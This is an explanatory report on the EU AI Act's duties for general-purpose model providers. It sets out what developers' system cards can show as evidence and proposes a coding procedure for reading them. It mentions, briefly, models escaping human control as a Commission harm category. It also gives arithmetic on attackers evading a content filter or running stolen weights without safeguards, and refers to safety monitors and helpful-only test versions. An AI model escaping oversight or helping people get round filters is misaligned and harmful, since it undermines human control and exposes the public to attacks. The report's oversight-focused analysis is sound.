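# Developer safety disclosures as evidence under the EU AI Act: what a structured reading of system cards can and cannot establish

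## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the documents developers write

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and they are stricter for riskier uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, the large trained networks that one company develops and many others build into products. A "provider" of such a model is a company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

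When these companies release a model, they usually publish a document, often a very long one, that describes the model, the tests they ran on it and the safeguards they added. This document is commonly called a system card. System cards are older than the Act, and Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties for providers, do not mention them. They still matter to the law because they are the nearest thing most people outside the companies have to evidence of whether a provider fulfils those duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

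### Which models the duties cover

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of its annotated copy of the Act, gives both definitions in full. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act,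 putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's examples of large-scale harm include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material.

Neither definition contains a number. The numbers used to apply them come from two sources and carry different legal weight. Both are amounts of training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model.

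The lower figure, 10^23 operations, comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding but set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement. The figure is only indicative. Freshfields notes that a model above it falls outside the definition if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images, and that a model below it can still qualify if it is general enough. The draft guidelines of April 2025 had set the threshold at 10^22.

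The Act itself sets the higher figure, 10^25 operations. Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute exceeds that figure. Article 52 lets a provider contest the classification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It may change the threshold as well, and its overview page describes the number as under review, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on its *Article 51* page still has 10^25.

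By a common approximation, the compute used to train an ordinary language model is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with two billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a little over the lower threshold. A model with two hundred billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 1.2 × 10^25, a little over the higher threshold. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter or token counts, so readers of their documents can rarely make this estimate and must rely on the provider or the Commission for a model's legal class.

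### What Articles 53 and 55 ask for

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page it contains four duties, each with its own audience. The provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask;
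- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training summary has to be public. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the duties on technical documentation and on information for other companies. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

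Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, from development through to use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Separately, a provider must notify the Commission if it has or is developing such a model.

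Article 55 does not require providers to publish the results. The Act's confidentiality rules cover information, including trade secrets, that the authorities obtain under Article 53 or 55. A system card is therefore distinct from the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, even where the two contain the same facts, and information missing from the card may still be in the confidential documentation.

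### The AI Office, the Code of Practice and the dates

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Only the Commission has the authority to supervise these models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" make it unclear what would satisfy the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is meant to reduce that uncertainty. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the Member States then confirmed it as an adequate tool for showing compliance. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright are meant for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory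 writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which sets out how the company assesses and limits systemic risk, and sends the AI Office a Model Report on each such model.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard brings a presumption of conformity. A signature shows that a company has chosen to demonstrate compliance through the Code, but it does not establish that the company has followed it. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code.

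A second code with a similar name covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content under Article 50. Help Net Security reported that more than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026. Signing it is not evidence about a company's compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

Articles 111 and 113 set the three dates that govern the duties. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces both articles from the official consolidated text.

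| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V, with Articles 53 and 55, begins to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for providers to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

During the first of those years, the duties were law but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. The AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, which it still regards as its first tool. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the three dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

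The last row of the table matters for reading system cards, because two cards with the same omission can be in quite different legal positions. The provider of a model that reached the market in May 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a model that reached the market in September 2025 came under the duties that same day.

### From model cards to system cards

These documents began with much smaller models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that every trained model should come with a short document stating what it was for, how well it performed and where it should not be used. The main concern was that a good average score can hide poor performance for particular groups of people, so the card was to break results down by factors such as age, sex or skin type. The worked examples, a detector of smiling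 faces and a classifier of toxic comments, each did a single task, and a few charts could show how well they did it.

A model that writes essays, code and medical advice does not fit the format proposed in 2019. Its behaviour depends not only on the trained network but also on content filters, the developer's instructions, usage rules and account monitoring. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and again for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card compared an early version of the model with the launched version and reported on testing by more than fifty outside experts. It described what had gone wrong in testing and what the company had done about it, which the 2019 proposal did not cover.

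Later in 2023, developers began to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each framework names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, and describes what the company will do when a model comes close to having them. Developers then began using system cards to report whether a model had crossed one of these thresholds, which made the cards longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long, and the longest release documents of 2026 exceed 200 pages.

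Four kinds of document are now in circulation, and they answer different questions.

| Document | What it is about | What a reader can expect in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card (in the 2019 sense) | One trained model | Intended use, performance, known limits, in a few pages |
| System card | A model at release, with the safeguards around it | Test results, safeguards, reasons for releasing it |
| Evaluation report | One test or group of tests | Method, conditions and results in more detail, sometimes from an outside tester |
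| Safety framework | The developer's policy across models | Capability thresholds and promised safeguards |

A document's title does not reliably show whether it is a model card or a system card, so readers have to go by the contents. Google publishes "model cards" for releases that OpenAI would cover in a system card, and Anthropic called its document a model card for Claude 3 in 2024 and a system card from early 2025. A company's published safety framework is also distinct from its Framework under the Code. The company may use much the same text for both, but the published framework is a public statement of policy that it can word as it likes, while the Framework under the Code has to meet the Code's requirements.

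### What "audit" can mean

The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to obtain an audit in the accounting sense, where an independent firm with access to a company's books checks its statements against a fixed standard and signs an opinion. Articles 53 and 55 list the provider's own duties and give no role to an outside auditor. The amendments of July 2026 did not add one, since the only provision they changed in Chapter V was Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice.

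A new Article 75a allows the AI Office to appoint "independent external experts and auditors", and Article 75 now provides for third-party assessment before certain high-risk products reach the market. Both provisions concern AI systems, not models. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model can come under Article 75a, so the Office might one day choose to have an auditor examine the chatbot, but the audit would cover the product rather than the model.

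Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do them. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing". The Code's Safety and Security chapter does commit signatories to independent external evaluation, with exceptions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Her description fits the Code better, though it can be argued from the Act alone. If outside testing has become part of the state of the art, a provider that does without it may fall short of Article 55(1)(a), but the article's wording does not settle this.

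Three activities go by the name of audit in this field, and they differ mainly in who controls access.

A Commission evaluation is an official examination of a model. Under Article 92, the AI Office may carry one out when the information it has requested is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings*, 2026). The AI Office is not required to use this power, so a model may never be examined while it is on the market.

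When a developer arranges an external evaluation, it decides who may test the model, and its agreement with the tester sets how long the testing lasts, which safeguards are switched off and what the tester may publish. Before the Commission's powers began, Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to directly test Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had raised concern about cyberattacks. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access, while OpenAI had offered access to its own GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. An external evaluation can be thorough and honest, and it supplies facts that no document could. But its scope is negotiated, and a system card that mentions one may give only the developer's summary of it.

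An outsider's review of documents requires no permission. A researcher, journalist or rating body compares what the company has published with a list of requirements. Anyone can repeat the work and dispute it line by line, which is its great advantage over the other two. But the reviewer has seen neither the model nor the internal records, so the findings concern the disclosure and do not amount to an audit of the model.

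A review of public documents can already establish whether a provider has published a summary of its training content. In August 2026, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had taken no part in its informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A system card can show that a provider reports having done adversarial testing, and perhaps how, but it may not contain enough detail to judge whether the protocols reflected the state of the art. Public documents deliberately reveal little about the security of the servers that hold the model. Because public evidence varies so much across the duties in Articles 53 and 55, anyone who uses system cards as evidence needs to determine which statements about a provider's compliance the documents can support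 and which require confidential records, access to the model or an independent test.

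## What the regulator can demand and what a published system card contains

A provider that follows the Code of Practice for a model with systemic risk must write five documents: the technical documentation, the information for companies that build on the model, the public summary of training content, the Framework and the Model Report. Only the training summary must always be public. The AI Office receives the Framework and the Model Report without having to request them, and it can request the technical documentation.

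A system card is not one of the five documents, although a developer may copy much of its text from them. Anyone using a card as evidence therefore sees only what the developer selected, so it helps to know what the developer could choose from.

### Technical documentation for the authorities

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. Its first section applies to all general-purpose models outside the open-source exemption, and its second section only to models with systemic risk. The Code turns each section into a checklist for companies.

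*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) contains a Model Documentation Form. Boxes beside each item show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities, or downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on the model). The items include the model's release dates and licence, its architecture, its intended uses, the main stages of training, the type and origin of the data, and the energy used in training. Many answers can be short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

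The form provides different levels of detail about the same item to different audiences. For example, the AI Office can obtain a model's parameter count to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a range. The provider picks this range from eight options, the highest of which is more than a trillion parameters.

The AI Office does not automatically hold a completed form for every model. It has to request information, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items it strictly needs for its work at that time. Signatories must keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. If a system card omits the parameter count, the provider's files should contain it, but the regulator may not have seen it either.

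*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the documentation for the second section of Annex XI. It requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. They need not store all these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks, so a file on a release decision may be newly assembled from older records.

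### Information for companies that build on the model

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what downstream providers must receive at a minimum. The list includes the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating the model, and the type and origin of the training data. (On the number of parameters, the Code's form settles for a range.)

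The list does not include test results, but Article 53 requires the information to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and a company could argue that it needs some test results to have that understanding. Under the Code, a signatory must answer these companies' requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* page explains that a company can also complain to the Commission if it believes a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55.

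The Act does not require providers to publish the Annex XII information, though developers put much of it, such as usage policies and maximum input sizes, on their product pages. A reader can therefore infer little from its absence from a system card, since the provider may have put it elsewhere or given it directly to customers.

### The public summary of training content

The Commission published the template for the training summary on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* follows recital 107 of the Act in saying that the summary should be broad in scope but, to protect trade secrets, need not be technically detailed.

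The confidential Model Documentation Form takes its data categories from the same template. These are publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, web-crawled material, user data, synthetic data, and data the provider collected by other means. A reader can use them to learn, for example, that a company trained on its users' data, but usually not whether a particular book was in the training set.

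Open-source developers have to publish the summary too, because releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about the model's training data, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its July guidelines. System cards often have a paragraph on training data, but this does not replace the summary, which has to follow the template.

### The Framework

The Framework describes a signatory's general method and can cover many models. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires it to define tiers of systemic risk, which the company uses to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and to outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and describe who in the company is responsible for what.

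A signatory must approve its Framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the signatory must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, including any instances in which it failed to follow the Framework. Developers' published safety frameworks contain tiers and safeguards of this kind, but a record of a company's own lapses is much less likely to be public and may be more useful to a regulator.

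### The Model Report

The Model Report is the document closest in purpose to a system card, and the Code's most demanding requirements apply to it. The chairs who led the drafting expected only about 5 to 15 providers to come under the systemic-risk duties, which include writing this report, according to the statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Commitment 7 sets out the report's contents in five measures, and two more measures cover updates and delivery to the AI Office.

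Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe the model's architecture, capabilities and training, how people use it or will use it, and how the versions on the market differ in their risks and safeguards. The signatory must also specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. Finally, it must provide the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

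Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders had a say. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company accepts a risk because no known technique reliably gets past its filters, and someone then publishes one, the justification no longer holds and Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report. The AI Office can hold a company to such a condition far more easily than to a general assurance of safety.

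Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. It requires all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, whereas a system card can contain whichever results the developer chose. The signatory must also describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, meaning the effort made to bring out what the model can do. It must compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where applicable. It must also describe its safety mitigations and their limitations, its security measures, and, in broad terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

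The same measure requires "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. Randomness matters because a developer who picks the examples can make an unusual run look typical. But if a software fault had spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while fifty would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and probably should for any evaluation that a company's case depends on.

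Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches any available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. A signatory that used no external evaluator must show that it met one of the Code's exceptions. Measure 7.5 adds information about developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new training technique or signs that a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) has become harder for people to read.

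The signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report at once. The interim report only has to contain the reasons for proceeding and the information on the wider risk picture. For about three weeks after release, the public system card may therefore contain more test results than the AI Office has received through the Model Report.

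If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the justification in its report, it must finish updating the report before it makes the change available. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

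### When the public gets a summary

Only Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to publish anything from the Framework and the Model Report. They must publish summaries of both, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

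The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first and the AI Office may disagree later. Samwald and colleagues do not mention system cards here, but a card could serve as the summary if it contained the two descriptions. Its omissions could then be legitimate removals, but an outsider cannot distinguish these from removals made for the company's convenience.

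Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different ways it could cause harm compared with an earlier reference model, if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains), and if there is no other reason to think it riskier. The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment, but a model that reached the market before the Code was published does not need this if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company must justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report. If there is no published summary, the public cannot tell from its absence whether the company was exempt, judged publication unnecessary or broke its promise.

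### Required items compared with published ones

The table below checks three 2025 releases against twelve items from the Code: Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May), OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August), and Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November), which came with a separate report under Google's safety framework. They illustrate what large developers chose to publish before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine them. Anthropic's card also predates the Code. Cards from 2026 may contain more. "Part" means that a release contains something on the subject but less than the Code requires.

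| Required item | Who can see it under the Code | In public release documents |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | AI Office on request; downstream providers get a range for the number | Part. Google called Gemini 3 Pro a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. None of the three gave a parameter count |
| Type and origin of training data | AI Office on request; downstream providers | Part. All three described broad categories |
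| Energy used in training | AI Office on request | Omitted by all three |
| Intended behaviour and system prompt | AI Office, in the Model Report | Part, and mostly outside the card. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution |
| Reasons for accepting the risk, with safety margins | AI Office, in the Model Report | Part. Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they had applied stricter safeguards as a precaution |
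| Conditions under which those reasons would fail | AI Office, in the Model Report | Usually omitted as a separate list |
| All relevant evaluation results, with methods | AI Office, in the Model Report | Part. Many results, with uneven detail on method |
| Random samples from each evaluation | AI Office, in the Model Report | Omitted. Anthropic printed excerpts that it had chosen to illustrate particular behaviours |
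| Comparison of risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | AI Office, in the Model Report | Part. OpenAI reported on capabilities and safeguards in separate sections |
| External evaluators' reports | AI Office, in the Model Report, where available | Part. Anthropic included findings by Apollo Research on an early version; METR published its own report on GPT-5 |
| Security measures | AI Office, in the Model Report | Part. Anthropic described its measures in a separate report |
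| Development plans for the next six months | AI Office, in the Model Report | Usually omitted |

System cards tend to omit two kinds of information. Energy use, parameter counts and development plans are commercially sensitive, and their absence reveals little about safety. Random samples and the conditions under which a justification fails would help an outsider check the developer's reasoning, and a company could publish at least some of these, after removing dangerous content, without revealing much to competitors.

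Items missing from a system card may be in the confidential documents, so an omission does not show whether the developer complied. A detailed entry is more useful because a developer that has published an evaluation's method and results can hardly claim later that it never ran the test or did not know the outcome.

### Models and products

The duties in Chapter V of the Act apply to the model, while a system card often describes the product built around it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, describes a system in ChatGPT, also called "GPT-5", that had a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. The card also describes a two-stage monitor for biological risks. One program detected conversations about biology, and a second judged whether their content was dangerous.

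A test of the whole product may not reveal much about the model inside it. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 100 requests for help with a cyberattack and gets usable help three times. If *p* is the share of requests for which the model writes a usable answer, and *b* is the share of those answers that a filter blocks, the tester observes a rate of *p* × (1 − *b*). A result of 3% fits both a model that almost never helps and has no filter (*p* = 3%, *b* = 0) and a model that helps with 60% of requests but has a filter that blocks 95% of those answers.

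The two products get the same test result but would behave very differently if the filter were weakened or removed. If attackers learned to disguise their requests so that the filter caught only half of the answers, the second product would help with 30% of the requests, while the first would still help with 3%. If someone stole the second product's model weights and ran them without the filter, the model would help with 60%. A card that reports only the 3% gives some information about the product as tested, but very little about the model's systemic risk.

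Even with the filter off, a model may refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and a refusal in a test may hide an ability that further training could bring out. For this reason, Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams, as appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. Under the Code's glossary, the "model" that a signatory assesses for systemic risk generally includes the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

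Results with safeguards on are still relevant to Article 55, because the provider has to mitigate risks as well as measure them, and a filter is a mitigation. Samwald and colleagues state that their chapter applies only to models, but they also want the assessment to consider reasonably foreseeable software around a model. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them. The comparison in Measure 7.3 needs two estimates of the risk, one with the safeguards in place and one with the model fully elicited. If a card does not specify which version the developer tested and which safeguards were on, a reader cannot tell which estimate the result belongs to.

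Conversely, a high score from a helpful-only version is evidence of a capability that ordinary users of the product may never be able to reach.

### What a signature proves

A signature does not show that a provider follows the Code. The Code also states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a provider that follows the Code could in principle still fail to comply with it.

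Signing the Code changes how the European Commission supervises a company. According to its guidelines, the Commission will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties in that chapter. In summer 2025, for example, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the duties on transparency and copyright. A list of signatories is therefore misleading unless it shows which chapters each company signed.

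Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to report the measures they have taken and show how these meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

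A good gap analysis could be stronger evidence than a signature, since it would have to match each duty with a specific measure. But the guidelines do not ask the company to publish it, so outsiders may never be able to compare the two.

### Model cards that claim compliance

Some developers write in a model card that the model complies with the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, examined how often this happens on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and demonstration application cards as they stood in late September 2026, about eight weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Two coders independently sorted the 2,000 cards that matched the search terms and agreed on about 95% of them.

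After removing false matches and cards not in English, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 belonged to models, and 955 of the model cards (94%) contained what they call a compliance or responsibility statement. The statement was typically a sentence or short paragraph in which the owner either affirmed that the model complied or passed the responsibility to whoever used it. They conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible for compliance and rarely explain how anyone achieved it, which makes it hard to determine whether the model complies.

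The study counted explicit mentions of the Act and did not check the documentation behind them, so the low count does not mean that nearly all models on the platform break the law. Many models are too small or too specialised to count as general-purpose, and others may fall under the open-source exemption. A card can also contain all the information that Annex XII requires without naming the Act.

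It did find at least one claim that rests on a misreading. The owner of one model wrote that it was not a general-purpose model because its training took less computation than the Act's threshold of 10^23 operations. That figure is an indicative threshold from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act. The owner might still have been right that the model was not general-purpose, but not for the reason given on the card.

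A bare statement of compliance is best treated as the developer's assertion. It can matter if the developer later claims that the Act never applied to it, but it is not evidence that the developer met a particular duty. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that such statements at least cite the parts of the documentation that fulfil each requirement. For example, if a card claimed compliance with Article 53(1)(d) and linked to the training summary, a reader could compare the summary with the template.

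## How to read a system card systematically: claims, codes and agreement between readers

A one-line claim of compliance is easy to classify as an assertion, but a 200-page system card mixes test scores with opinions, promises and descriptions of safeguards. Someone who already trusts or distrusts the developer can find passages to support either view. A structured reading makes such selective reading harder. The reader answers the same questions about every document, using written rules, and notes the passage behind each answer. Another person can then repeat the work and see exactly where the two readings differ.

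The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, has done a comparable exercise. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and does not evaluate the models.

The procedure has seven steps:

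1. Fix the set of documents and save a dated copy of each.
2. Split the relevant text into single claims.
3. Record which model version, safeguards and date each claim concerns.
4. Code each claim on a fixed scale.
5. Have a second reader code the same claims without seeing the first reader's codes.
6. Settle the disagreements and write down the reasons.
7. Publish the codebook (the questions, permitted answers and decision rules), the codes and the passages behind them.

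### Fixing the documents

Developers often change system cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and by 29 September its change log had six entries. OpenAI had corrected the scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It had also removed a chart, rewritten parts of the alignment section, and added appendices on two more models and a new product. A citation to the card therefore identifies a specific version only if it includes a date.

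The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that on 10 February the company added one word to a commitment, narrowing it from "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched its commitment in the Opus 4.5 card. The correction may be innocent, but a small, cheap model that outperformed Opus 4.5 might be covered only by the first wording. Anthropic's original *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is a separate file at another web address and has no changelog, so someone who kept only that file would not learn of the correction.

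*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, recommends that companies treat each version of a document as an unchangeable record of one point in time. An outside reader can do the same by saving the file with its address and the time of download. A hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, also helps because it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If a card is published as a web page, the saved copy needs to include the charts, since many scores appear nowhere else.

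The reader must also decide in advance which documents to include, because a system card often relies on definitions in other documents. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing Anthropic's judgements from June and September needs both the old and new definitions, because the threshold may have kept its name while its meaning changed.

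### Splitting the text into claims

A claim here is a statement that can be true or false independently of the statements around it. Many sentences in system cards contain several claims. For example, Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards that it applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. That sentence contains two claims, one about each earlier model.

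The claim about Fable 5 also needs a date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. "The same safeguards as Fable 5" could therefore mean the filters before or after that change. The card dates from late September, so the phrase more likely refers to the looser filters, but the reader should record the ambiguity rather than guess.

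Model names can also mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The reader therefore has to record which configuration each test covered.

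The AI Research Center, a documentation and evaluation programme, recommends in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that a reviewer establish several facts before accepting any claim. They include the version tested, the configuration, the data and scoring, who produced the evidence, and what future change would invalidate the conclusion. A coding sheet can have a field for each. Here is a shortened entry for one claim in OpenAI's card:

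| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra scores 55.78% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions |
| Passage | Section on multimodal virology troubleshooting, card as revised on 29 September 2026 |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, trained to refuse some dual-use requests |
| Safeguards around the model | Not stated in the passage |
| Tester | OpenAI, with questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks |
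| Date of the test | Not stated in the passage |
| Code | Result given |

The two readers should agree on the list of claims before either starts coding. If each splits the text separately, one may find 40 claims and the other 55, making it impossible to calculate how often their codes agree.

A list drawn only from the text would miss whatever the developer left out, so the codebook also needs questions written beforehand, such as whether the developer reports a test of the model's knowledge of chemical weapons. If the card contains an answer, the reader codes that claim; otherwise, the reader codes the question as "not mentioned".

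### A scale of support

Each claim or question receives one of six codes for how much of the evidence a reader can see. The examples come from the chemical and biological part of OpenAI's card.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | The chosen documents contain nothing on the question | A capability test specific to chemical weapons |
| Asserted | The developer states something without describing how it found out | One set of 60 questions is "uncontaminated", meaning that the model did not see it in training |
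| Method described | The developer explains how it tested or measured something but gives no result | OpenAI uses automated probes to detect refusals, with no error rate for the probes |
| Result given | The developer describes the test and reports the result | The 55.78% score on virology troubleshooting |
| Result checkable from published material | An outsider could trace or repeat the result without the developer's help | The expert scores behind the virology threshold, which SecureBio reported in a preprint |
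| Result confirmed by a named outsider | An outside body has tested the same claim and given its own account of the finding | No claim in this part of the card, on the card alone |

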